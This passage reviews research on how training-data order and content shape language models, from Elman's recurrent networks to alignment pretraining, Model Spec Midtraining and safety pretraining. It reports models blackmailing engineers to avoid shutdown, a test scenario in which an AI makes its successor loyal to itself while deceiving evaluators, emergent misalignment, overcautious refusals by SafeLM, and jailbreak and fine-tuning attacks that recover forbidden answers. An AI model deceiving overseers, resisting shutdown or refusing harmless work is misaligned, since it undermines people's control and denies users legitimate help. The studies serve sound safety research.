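Parents' speech becomes more complex as children grow, so the order of that speech might help a model learn even if its content does not. In the classic demonstration, *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) trained a small recurrent network, which processes one word at a time and feeds its previous internal state back in as memory. The training text was in an artificial language with sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict the next word, the network had to keep track of whether each subject was singular or plural, often across a clause between the subject and its verb.

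The network failed when it was trained on the full language from the start. It might continue "The boys who the girl" with "chase", which does not agree with "girl", and then correctly choose "see" to agree with "boys". Elman next divided the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each, with the share of complex sentences rising from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. This time the network learned the language and could handle new sentences.

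Elman pointed out that children, unlike this network, hear complex sentences from the beginning, and that their memory and attention improve as they grow. He therefore gave the network the full language again but erased its memory after every three or four words. In later phases he extended the limit to four or five words, then five or six, then six or seven, and finally removed it. The first phase took longer, but the network eventually did about as well as it had with the ordered sentences.

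Limiting a network's memory has much the same effect as training it on simple text. *Learning and development*, a summary of Elman's argument, explains that a network that can hold only a few words in memory effectively learns from simple sentences plus noise. It picks up basic distinctions, such as singular and plural, which guide what it learns later. A network that starts without such a limit may settle on a solution that works most of the time but ignores the grammar.

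The result fitted a 1990 proposal by Newport, who had earlier questioned whether mothers' simple sentences teach grammar. People who first meet a language later in childhood end up less proficient in it, and Newport suggested that growing mental abilities may be the cause. On this "less is more" hypothesis, a young child's limited memory helps by breaking language into small pieces, while an older learner takes in larger stretches and has more trouble finding the parts within them.

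Later simulations cast serious doubt on Elman's result. In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997) used the same kind of network and a similar language, but added restrictions on meaning. For example, only dogs could bark or be walked, and only people could walk them. They compared networks that started with simple sentences to networks trained throughout on a corpus of 75% complex sentences. They ran each schedule 20 times on each of six versions of the language.

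Starting with simple sentences did not help in any of the six, and it made the results worse overall. The harm was greater when the restrictions on meaning also linked relative clauses to the nouns they described, as they do in English. These links provide clues that help the network learn to keep track of a noun until the main verb arrives. For example, if a clause includes "bark", the noun it describes must be a dog. Rohde and Plaut also argue that these networks learn short-range patterns first anyway, so arranging the text for them is unnecessary.

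They did find one case in which starting small helped, but the corpus was unlike any natural language. Every sentence in the final corpus was complex, and the main clause had no connection with the clause inside it, not even agreement. The average error was 0.064 when training started with simple sentences and 0.105 when it didn't.

Rohde and Plaut tried to reproduce Elman's failure by copying his training settings as closely as they could. Starting with the full language was still better, but both schedules did far worse with his settings than with Rohde and Plaut's. Elman's network therefore probably failed on the full language partly because of how he trained it, though they could not identify the exact cause. *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999) reached the same conclusion about networks with limited memory. *More is more in language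 learning*, a review of the evidence from people, finds little or no evidence that limited mental capacity helps learners and ample evidence that greater capacity does.

### Ordering text for newer models

Feng and colleagues tested the effect of training on speech in the order children hear it. They sorted the CHILDES conversations by the child's age, divided them into five blocks, and trained GPT-2 on each block ten times before moving to the next. They did the same in reverse order and in random order. For TinyDialogues, they used the four ages as blocks.

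| Order | CHILDES, grammar | TinyDialogues, grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest first | 75.6% | 78.2% |
| Oldest first | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| Random | 76.9% | 79.5% |

Repeated runs varied by one to two points in most conditions, so these differences mean little. Word-similarity scores barely changed either. The CHILDES comparison is a limited test, because most of the conversations involve children aged two to five and the blocks may not differ much in difficulty. TinyDialogues covers a wider range of ages, and the natural order gave no benefit there either.

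The order of utterances within a conversation may matter slightly. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the utterances in each CHILDES conversation, GPT-2's grammar score fell from 78.3% to 77.3%, and its word similarity score fell more. Shuffling had almost no effect on TinyDialogues. This may be because its utterances, at about thirteen words, can usually be understood alone, while the four-word utterances typical of CHILDES often make sense only in context.

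Huebner and colleagues found that the order of the training data had a large effect. BabyBERTa scored 80.3% when it trained on speech to children before the simplified news articles, and 74.3% in the opposite order. To test whether the news articles were simply a better corpus to finish on, they repeated the experiment with Wikipedia in place of the speech, and order made no significant difference. They concluded that speech to children prepares a model for harder text.

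That check does not rule out forgetting. A model that finishes on very short, repetitive utterances may lose some of what it learned from the articles, while one that finishes on Wikipedia would not. The experiment also compared only two fixed orders. Huebner and colleagues mention that training in a fixed order gave worse results overall than drawing sentences at random, so even the better order is not a reason to stop shuffling.

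Many other researchers have tried such methods in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train the best model on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. In its first official corpora, 39% of the text came from sources that resemble what children hear or read. Many early entrants sorted sentences by how common their words were or how well a model could predict them. After the first round, in 2023, the organisers reported that most attempts to order the text had failed, though a few brought modest gains. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round with a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

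The best recent entries adjusted the difficulty during training by changing the learning task rather than by giving the model simpler sentences first. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the system that won the 10-million-word track for language tasks in 2025, a masked model that changes which words it hides as training goes on. Other strong entries combined predicting the next word with filling in hidden ones.

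## Adding documents about how AI systems behave

The web contains a lot of text about artificial intelligence, including novels in which a computer turns on its crew and research papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers. A language model trained on this text learns what people expect of AI, and developers then tell it that it is an AI assistant. If the model applies those expectations to itself, its behaviour will depend partly on how people have described AI, and an experimenter could change that behaviour by adding different descriptions to the training data.

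Researchers call an AI system aligned if it pursues the goals its developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals, for example by deceiving people or resisting shutdown.

### From reading about AI to acting as one

In out-of-context learning, a model learns a statement during training and later acts on it in a different setting, without the prompt repeating it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training text included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model wrote in German when the researchers told it to respond as Pangolin.

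Models seem to draw on fiction about AI too. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants and wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, with a line about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example of a dangerous goal in stories of AI takeover. Post-training seems unlikely to have encouraged that goal, so the model probably took it from the pretraining corpus.

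In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call the harmful version of this process self-fulfilling misalignment, in which text about misaligned AI makes the resulting model less aligned. They define the alignment prior as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when prompted to act as a persona, meaning a character with consistent traits and values.

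The persona selection model is a broader theory of the same kind. It holds that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, among them real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond in that way, and so are statements about AI in the corpus. In its simplest form this is Bayes' rule:

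odds of a misaligned Assistant after training = odds before training × (probability of the examples if it is misaligned / probability if it is aligned)

A new corpus could change a model's predictions about AI without changing its values, just as a novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without wanting to kill anyone. The comparison fits only if something besides the persona drives the model's behaviour. If the network only simulates characters, changing its predictions about the Assistant is enough, because those predictions determine the choices users see. But if the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them, better documents might improve how it plays the role without changing those goals. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. Experimenters can at least check whether a preference extends to new tasks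 and whether the model still acts on it when something else conflicts with it.

### Four models and one per cent of the text

Tice and colleagues trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model trained on the ordinary text. For the second, a keyword filter removed text about AI and text that portrayed other intelligent non-human beings negatively. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating documents that had passed the filter. The other two models trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems behaving well, and the other's described them behaving badly.

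To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. It based 2,671 of them on articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 on a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the scenarios from articles and podcasts, so the textbook scenarios show whether the effect extends to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

One scenario comes from a passage in *AI 2027*, a fictional account of rapid AI progress, in which an AI called Agent-4 works out how to make its successor loyal to itself. In the test question, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor adopt the goals in the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the model's own values while it appears to evaluators to follow the specification. The second option is misaligned, but a model might choose it because preserving its own values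 would help an AI with almost any goal.

For this scenario, the researchers gave a generator model the situation, the action the AI takes, the action it rejects and a few themes. They asked for a specific type of document, such as a news article, a lecture or a film plot summary. The document had to explain how the AI's preferences led to its decision and why it rejected the alternative, without repeating the wording of the options. One textbook chapter, "Aligning a Successor AI to Official Goals", describes a highly capable AI that could secretly preserve its own values but chooses the official goals. A companion chapter in the other corpus has much the same structure, but the AI keeps its own values and deceives the evaluators. Each corpus had about 2,800 documents per scenario.

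In the test, the base model read that it was an AI, then read the scenario and two options, and answered with a letter. The researchers averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt that varied in layout and option order. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two columns give results after post-training for the scenarios with matching documents. "HHH" marks a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that describes the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

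| Training text | Base model, matching documents | Base model, no matching documents | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Ordinary plus misaligned AI | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Ordinary plus aligned AI | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.3 |

Adding documents about aligned AI cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, a much larger drop than filtering produced. The drop was about as large on scenarios that the documents didn't cover. Adding documents about misaligned AI had a small effect on the scenarios they covered and none on the others.

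Misaligned choices fell by 14 points with filtering, but the experiment can't show how much of that drop came from removing negative portrayals of AI. The researchers accepted many false alarms in order to catch nearly all text about misaligned AI, so the filter also removed neutral articles on machine learning, software and military affairs.

### After post-training

All four models then had the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations followed by about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained on documents about aligned AI still made far fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, 13% against 35%. Its rate had risen slightly from 9%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests from users and had little to do with deception or power-seeking by the AI.

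The model trained on documents about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, at 27%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training, which is also relevant to whether developers should rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. But the same documents did lasting harm when they came late in training. The researchers also made versions with the synthetic text only in midtraining, or only in a final stage of one billion tokens after midtraining. Both used about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly a tenth of the amount in the main experiment.

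| When the documents appeared | Aligned AI, base model | Aligned AI, post-trained | Misaligned AI, base model | Misaligned AI, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Final stage only | 0.9 | 15.2 | 73.5 | 45.7 |

Before post-training, the later the documents appeared in training, the more they changed the model's choices. After post-training, adding aligned documents only in the final stage worked almost as well as including them throughout, while adding them only in midtraining worked noticeably worse. There is no obvious reason for midtraining to be the worst option, and with only one model per row, the order could easily be due to chance. Training on 500 million tokens at the end gave most of the benefit, so a developer would not need to repeat pretraining to get it.

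The post-trained models' average score across seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45% when aligned documents appeared throughout, and to 47% when they came later. The largest losses were 11 points each on an easy science test and a test of physical common sense. A model given both filtering and aligned documents throughout lost almost nothing on those two tests but lost 11 points on mathematics. This inconsistency suggests that part of the loss is ordinary variation between runs.

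The documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer begins to behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues trained the four models further on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and no corpus was consistently better than the others. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model trained on the aligned documents and then on the financial advice recommended absolute censorship.

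Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of why this could happen. Suppose the probability that the Assistant is a misaligned character is 45% without the documents and 9% with them. The documents then reduce the odds from 0.82 to 0.10, a factor of about eight. If a harmful answer is twice as likely to come from a misaligned character as from an aligned one, three such answers multiply the odds by eight, which roughly cancels the effect of the documents. Gradient descent does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, and the examples in a training set aren't independent pieces of evidence. Even so, a dataset of harmful answers can outweigh a large shift in the prior.

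### How much the 45-to-9 drop can support

The researchers wrote the documents from the test questions, so a model may have learned the right answers to this kind of question and little else. The textbook scenarios rule out simple memorising, since no documents covered them. But a single model wrote both sets of questions from the same instructions, and the sets share a two-option format and overlapping themes. In the published examples, the aligned option often has the AI report something to human overseers "even though" this has a downside. A model that had read thousands of documents praising transparency and oversight could pick such options in any scenario because they resemble those documents.

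Tice and colleagues also tried two less targeted corpora, and both worked far less well than the scenario documents. One consisted of public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast machine. The other contained stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special token. The researchers acknowledge that the scenario documents may have done better mainly because they were closer to the test, though many of the stories' tokens also describe plot and scenery. On a standard personality test, the scenario documents hardly changed the models' answers on the five main traits, which is another sign that the effect is narrow.

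Because each question has two options, a model that guesses will choose the misaligned one half the time. The ordinary model's 45% therefore shows only a slight preference for aligned choices, and the 51% for the model trained on misaligned documents is about what guessing would give. These two results are weak evidence that web text or bad examples give a model a misaligned character. Guessing can't explain the 9%, or the 67% and 74% from later insertion. The 67% and 74% are better evidence that documents about misaligned AI do harm.

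The questions are mostly sound. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A few questions are debatable. In one, the option marked as aligned has an AI pass on safety-critical information through a channel it isn't authorised to use.

Each condition had a single training run because a full run cost about $35,000. The published error margins, mostly one or two points, measure variation across the eight versions of the prompt, not across repeated training runs. Chance is very unlikely to explain the fall from 45% to 9%, especially since every model trained with aligned documents showed a large fall. It could more plausibly explain the six-point rise in the main experiment.

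That small rise is also strange under the simplest account of what a model learns, which is that it matches the frequencies in its training text. On that account, the aligned documents would have to outweigh the relevant natural text by four to one to lower the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, since 45/(100 + 400) = 9%. The same quantity of misaligned documents should then raise the share to (45 + 400)/500, or 89%, but the measured share was 51%. Tice and colleagues found that this model's misaligned choices dropped substantially early in midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. They have no clear explanation for this.

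Developers can also reach low rates of misaligned choices without these documents. OLMo 2 7B, an existing open model trained without them, made misaligned choices 17% of the time with no system prompt and 8% with the HHH one, compared with 13% and 9% for the model trained on aligned documents. The comparison with otherwise identical models shows that the documents helped, but it doesn't show that they can do something ordinary training can't. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of the misaligned documents tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning and did not carry over to more realistic tests.

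Tice and colleagues describe their scenarios as measuring how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave. They show convincingly that documents can change this prediction, and that after post-training the change also appears in the assistant's own answers to multiple-choice questions. The test does not require the model to carry out the action it picks.

### Compassion for animals

Developers already train their models heavily to be honest and to accept oversight, which complicates tests of those values. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) avoided this difficulty by choosing compassion for animals, which ordinary post-training rarely addresses. They also asked whether documents teach a value better than examples of the desired answers do.

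They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an already post-trained model with 8 billion parameters, on about 2,500 examples, either documents or question-and-answer pairs. The documents resembled institutional reports and policy papers. They all came from a template that presented a supposed research finding that an AI which learns to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant also comes to empathise with creatures other than humans. The institution, field and type of document varied. The documents portrayed competent institutions as taking welfare into account and getting better results, but never told the reader to care about animals. Each question-and-answer pair had a user's question about an animal and a compassionate reply.

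The researchers then tested the models with ANIMA, a set of 26 open-ended questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and urban planning. A judge model marked each answer pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria applied, such as whether it offered a less harmful alternative. After the first test, the researchers trained both models further on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

| Ordinary examples added afterwards | Documents | Question-and-answer pairs |
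|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on the documents scored much higher at first. Its lead shrank to six points after 2,500 ordinary examples and was no longer significant after 5,000. The gap narrowed partly because the other model's score rose by ten points between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, even though those examples had nothing to do with animals. The test therefore seems to measure how well an answer is constructed as well as how compassionate it is.

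The documents supplied 5.12 million relevant training tokens and the pairs 0.19 million, because documents are longer and because the model trained on pairs learned only from the replies. This 27-fold difference is large enough to explain the initial gap even if the document format has no advantage of its own. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this and say that the experiment compares two whole procedures.

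A separate experiment with a different control gives a better estimate of what the content contributed. The researchers trained one model on documents about animal welfare and another on documents about urban density, made in the same way. The first scored 55.7% on ANIMA and the second 44.8%, so the animal welfare content added about 11 points in this set-up. The model trained on animal welfare also showed more compassion towards humans on a separate test, although its documents never mentioned them, and the difference remained after ordinary instruction training. This is some evidence that the model learned a general concern for welfare, but the test had only 15 questions.

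The choice of judge is another weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and marked the answers, and the researchers have not yet compared its marks with those of human experts. When three generators filled in the same templates, the model trained on Gemini's documents scored 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok 4 Fast's. The researchers suggest that Gemini writes better training data, but the judge may equally have favoured a model trained on Gemini's own writing, a bias that Li, Sun and colleagues found in their 2025 work on preference leakage.

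Brazilek and Tidmarsh also tested the persona explanation directly. They made two corpora of 5,400 documents, both in favour of animal welfare, but only one attributed compassion to AI assistants. The version about AI assistants made the model noticeably more compassionate. Reminding the model in the system prompt that it was such an assistant increased its compassion slightly, but not significantly. One would expect that reminder to matter if the documents worked by describing a character, so the results only partly support the persona explanation.

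### Teaching the reasons behind a value

Examples of good conduct usually fit more than one motive. An assistant that always recommends the cheaper of two products might care about the customer's budget or dislike the expensive brand, and these motives will eventually lead to different choices. Model Spec Midtraining is meant to teach the intended motive before the model trains on such examples. It starts from a model specification, which is a developer's account of how a model should behave. The model first trains on synthetic documents that connect the specified behaviour to the values behind it, then on examples of the behaviour.

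The method's developers illustrated it with an experiment on a preference for cream cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six existing models. One set of documents tied the preference to affordability and another to America. Some of the models then trained on examples that favoured cream cheese, and the researchers measured how much each model favoured affordability or America in general.

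Documents about America might make a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever examples follow. To isolate the way documents change what a model learns from the examples, Baines and colleagues calculated:

interaction = score with both − score with examples only − score with documents only + score with neither

Suppose the four scores are 70, 40, 50 and 30. The documents add 20 points without the examples and 30 points with them, so the interaction is 10. In the actual experiment, the interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Llama had the largest interaction for America and none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo showed the opposite. Much of the documents' effect was direct, and in three of the models pro-American sentiment was stronger without the cream-cheese examples than with them.

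The method did better on agentic misalignment tests, which are closer to its purpose. These tests place a model in a fictional dilemma where it can act on its own. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier round in which some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The table shows the percentage of misaligned actions that the method's developers reported for two 32-billion-parameter models, and the percentage that Baines and colleagues found when they retested the released models.

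| Training | Qwen2.5, reported | Qwen2.5, re-tested | Qwen3, reported | Qwen3, re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 68 | 67.4 | 54 | 50.9 |
| Examples of good conduct | 48 | 47.9 | 14 | 14.0 |
| Documents, then examples | 5 | 3.3 | 7 | 10.7 |

The original results hold up well. Without the documents, Qwen2.5 misbehaved in about half the cases, and with them it rarely did. For Qwen3, the examples alone had already produced most of the improvement. Baines and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 with a few examples that contradicted the specification. When these made up 2% of the examples, the rate of misaligned actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. At 20%, the rate with the documents was 67%, which is what ordinary instruction training would have produced.

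A second experiment by the same team separates what a model says it values from what it does. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who assign trading voyages to crews under a charter that favours qualified crews with the least recent work and ignores cost. The model then practised on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the most profitable choice. In later assignments where the charter required a less profitable crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Another model had the same practice but was trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, and it chose the most profitable crew 92% of the time, so the documents determined how each model interpreted the same examples.

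Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 (2%) of the practice assignments with ones that put profit ahead of the charter. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. But in conversation it still recalled the rules and endorsed them about as often as before, so a researcher who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

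## Unsafe behaviour learned from safe data

Instead of adding documents about good behaviour, a developer can try to remove everything harmful from the training text, but experiments with controlled corpora show that this does not guarantee a safe model. Models generalise beyond the text they read, so a model may work out harmful information from harmless statements. Under some conditions, it can also pick up traits of the model that generated its training text, even if the text never mentions them.

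### Labelling harmful text instead of deleting it

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept the harmful text and labelled it. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before it. To generate text, they prompted the trained model with the "good" marker.

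Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are insulting and the classifier catches 90 of them. An ordinary model learns to write insults 10% of the time. A model trained with markers learns two sets of frequencies, and after the "good" marker the rate is 10 in 910, or 1.1%. Deleting the 90 sentences would give the same 1.1%, but the model would learn nothing from them.

In the experiment, the average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with markers. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the results, so insults it cannot recognise would go undetected in both. Korbak and colleagues also tested two other goals, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for code. Filtering competed well with markers at reducing unwanted output, but on these two goals it damaged general ability more than any other method. Models trained with markers were still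 vulnerable to deliberate provocation, and their toxicity kept rising over ten rounds of it.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that deleting toxic text also makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text on purpose. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. More 4chan text made the base models more toxic, but it also let probes detect toxicity in their activations more accurately. After the researchers adjusted those activations to suppress toxicity, models that had seen a moderate amount of toxic text were less toxic than models that had seen none. The benefit depends on this adjustment, so a developer who added toxic text and released the base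 model without it would be releasing a more toxic model.

### Filtering, rewriting and tagging the web

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined several of these methods in SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web text from 0 (safest) to 5 and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite unsafe passages as lessons, podcasts and other formats, which produced about 100 billion tokens. For example, one web page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains the history and the racism behind it.

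The researchers turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. They then turned these dialogues into articles they called moral education. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe passages. When the finished model generates text, a search procedure drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

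All the models had safety post-training, after which they almost never complied with harmful requests. Differences between them appeared only after the researchers trained them further on harmless mathematics problems. The table gives the attack success rate after this further training, which is the share of attempts to get a harmful answer that succeeded.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
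|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | About 8% |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model cannot learn how to respond to harmful content if it has never been trained on any. But post-training included harmful requests for every model, and restricting the corpus also made it less varied, so the five-point rise has other possible explanations. The later improvements are larger, though some of that gain may be practice for the test, because the refusal dialogues closely resemble the answers that score well on it.

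When the researchers used warning tags only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%, almost four times as high as with tags in pretraining. This suggests that the tags' effect depended partly on the model seeing them early in training.

Image generators also produce unsafe content after training on safe data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that a generator trained only on images a safety classifier had approved still gave unsafe outputs 16.6% of the time. Unsafe images that the classifier missed don't seem to be the main reason, because the rate was still 13.6% when four separate judges had to approve every image. Neither result shows where the unsafe behaviour came from, since nobody can list everything that millions of images or web pages imply.

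### Working out a forbidden fact

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by inventing a small world, MedSafetyWorld, in which they know every fact. It has 10,000 made-up compounds and 1,500 outcomes, such as reduced appetite or better concentration, each either safe or unsafe. A program links compounds to outcomes at random and writes each link in many different wordings. Some outcomes occur only when two compounds are combined.

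A forward statement goes from the compound to the outcome, and a reverse statement goes from the outcome to a compound that produces it. This gives four categories.

| | Safe outcome | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | "Drug A lowers blood pressure" | "Drug B causes heart failure" |
| Reverse | "To lower blood pressure, take drug A" | "To cause heart failure, use drug B" |

Only reverse statements about unsafe outcomes count as harmful. A forward statement about an unsafe outcome is a side-effect warning that patients and doctors need. The two statements about drug B contain the same fact, but the reverse statement is harmful because of the question it answers.

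Li and colleagues trained models with 135 million parameters from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of this text. They removed every harmful statement from the filtered version, which still included the fact that drug B causes heart failure, along with forward and reverse statements about safe outcomes. A model with limited capacity can predict all of this text with less of that capacity if it learns a general way to get from an outcome back to its compounds. It can then apply the same method to heart failure, even though the corpus contained no reverse statements about heart failure.

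Models don't automatically learn to reverse facts. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) describes models fine-tuned on statements that named an invented person and then described them. Given the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. MedSafetyWorld differs because its corpus includes examples of reversal with other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar effect with biographies: varied accounts of some people made facts about other people easier to retrieve. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned only on a function's inputs and outputs could also compute its inverse, so reversal is possible in other settings.

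Some of the result may have a simpler cause, because the corpus also includes sentences that mention a compound and its outcome together without saying that one causes the other. If some of these name an unsafe outcome first, the model could learn to predict the compound directly from the outcome, without a general method for reversing facts. Either way, the model would learn the forbidden answer from text that the filter allows.

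After pretraining, every model learned to answer permitted questions and refuse direct harmful requests. Li and colleagues then tested the models with inference-stage attacks, which change only the model's input, and fine-tuning attacks, which train it further. The fine-tuning in this experiment used only harmless examples. An attack succeeded if the model named a compound that actually causes the unsafe outcome.

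| Treatment of the harmful statements | Inference-stage attacks | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Removed, with safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |
| Removed with every other mention of unsafe outcomes | Near zero | Near zero |

Guessing cannot explain the 30.6%. There are 20,000 links from single compounds, or about 13 for each outcome, so a compound picked at random would be right only about 0.13% of the time. The filtered model had learned the answers and would give them once an attack got past its refusals.

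Rewriting did worse than filtering. The rewritten statements describe the outcome as dangerous, but if they still name the compound, the model can learn the link between the two directly. This is consistent with the benefit of rewriting in SafeLM, where most of the rewritten pages taught history or ethics rather than stating a single dangerous fact.

Removing every mention of an unsafe outcome worked, but the model's accuracy on permitted questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Those questions include ones about side effects, which its training data no longer covered. If the test had equal numbers of its three kinds of permitted question and the model was equally accurate on each, getting every side-effect question wrong would lower accuracy from 73.5% to 49%. The deleted knowledge could therefore account for the entire drop, though losing that knowledge is still serious for a medical assistant.

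The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it covers a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrow behaviour. MedSafetyWorld suggests this is partly because a narrow filter leaves related facts from which the model can rebuild the missing one. LittleLearner's filter removed nearly all mathematics above elementary-school level, and the model could not rebuild the missing knowledge.

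The invented world probably makes inference easier than real text would. Li and colleagues wrote each single-compound link in 1,400 wordings, and every relation has the same simple form. A real corpus might mention a dangerous fact only a few times, in long documents about something else. The experiment shows that a model can learn forbidden answers from permitted text, but it doesn't measure how often this happens when models train on web text.

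### Safety reflections

A safety reflection is a short note that labels the preceding text safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, gives the type of harm. Li and colleagues split each document into short segments and placed a reflection after each one. They followed each unsafe label with a marker that ends the document, so the model learns to stop. They used the same format in post-training.

Reflections teach the model to check its own output, but they don't remove the forbidden knowledge. In MedSafetyWorld, the model with reflections answered 75% of permitted questions correctly and could presumably still work out the harmful answers. Using reflections only in post-training was not enough there, because inference-stage attacks then succeeded 44.2% of the time, compared with 7.6% when the reflections were also in pretraining.

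Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. A small classifier supplied the labels. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer under the most successful type of inference-stage attack.

| Stages with reflections | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| None | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% |
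| Both | 7.5% |

Here post-training produced most of the improvement. Reflections in pretraining helped only when post-training also included them, partly by making the model better at recognising unsafe text. The model trained on reflections in both stages caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the model trained on them only in post-training. General ability hardly changed: the average score on six tests was 46.8%, compared with 47.6% without reflections.

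In a smaller experiment with 360-million-parameter models, more frequent reflections led to fewer unsafe answers. Under the same attack, 21% of answers were unsafe with a reflection at least every 100 words, compared with 39% with one every 300 words. A model that judges only finished segments can also write something harmful before it stops, and longer segments leave room for more harmful text.

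Li and colleagues also tested SafeLM, and its attack success rate rose above 75% after training on harmful examples. It had also become overcautious, refusing, for example, to write a travel itinerary for Japan in the style of Shakespeare on the grounds that the style was inappropriate. Maini and colleagues had found no loss of helpfulness on their test of harmless requests that sound harmful. SafeLM had different post-training and about six times as many pretraining tokens, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reflections.

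Resistance to fine-tuning depends on who controls the model. In the main test, the developer mixed a few of the original safety examples into the new training data and made the model begin each answer with a reflection. After harmless fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 0% of the time with these measures and 20.8% without them. After harmful fine-tuning, the rates were 7% and 79.5%. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave the measures out, so reflections protect a model behind a company's interface much better than one whose weights are public.

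### Traits that pass through unrelated text

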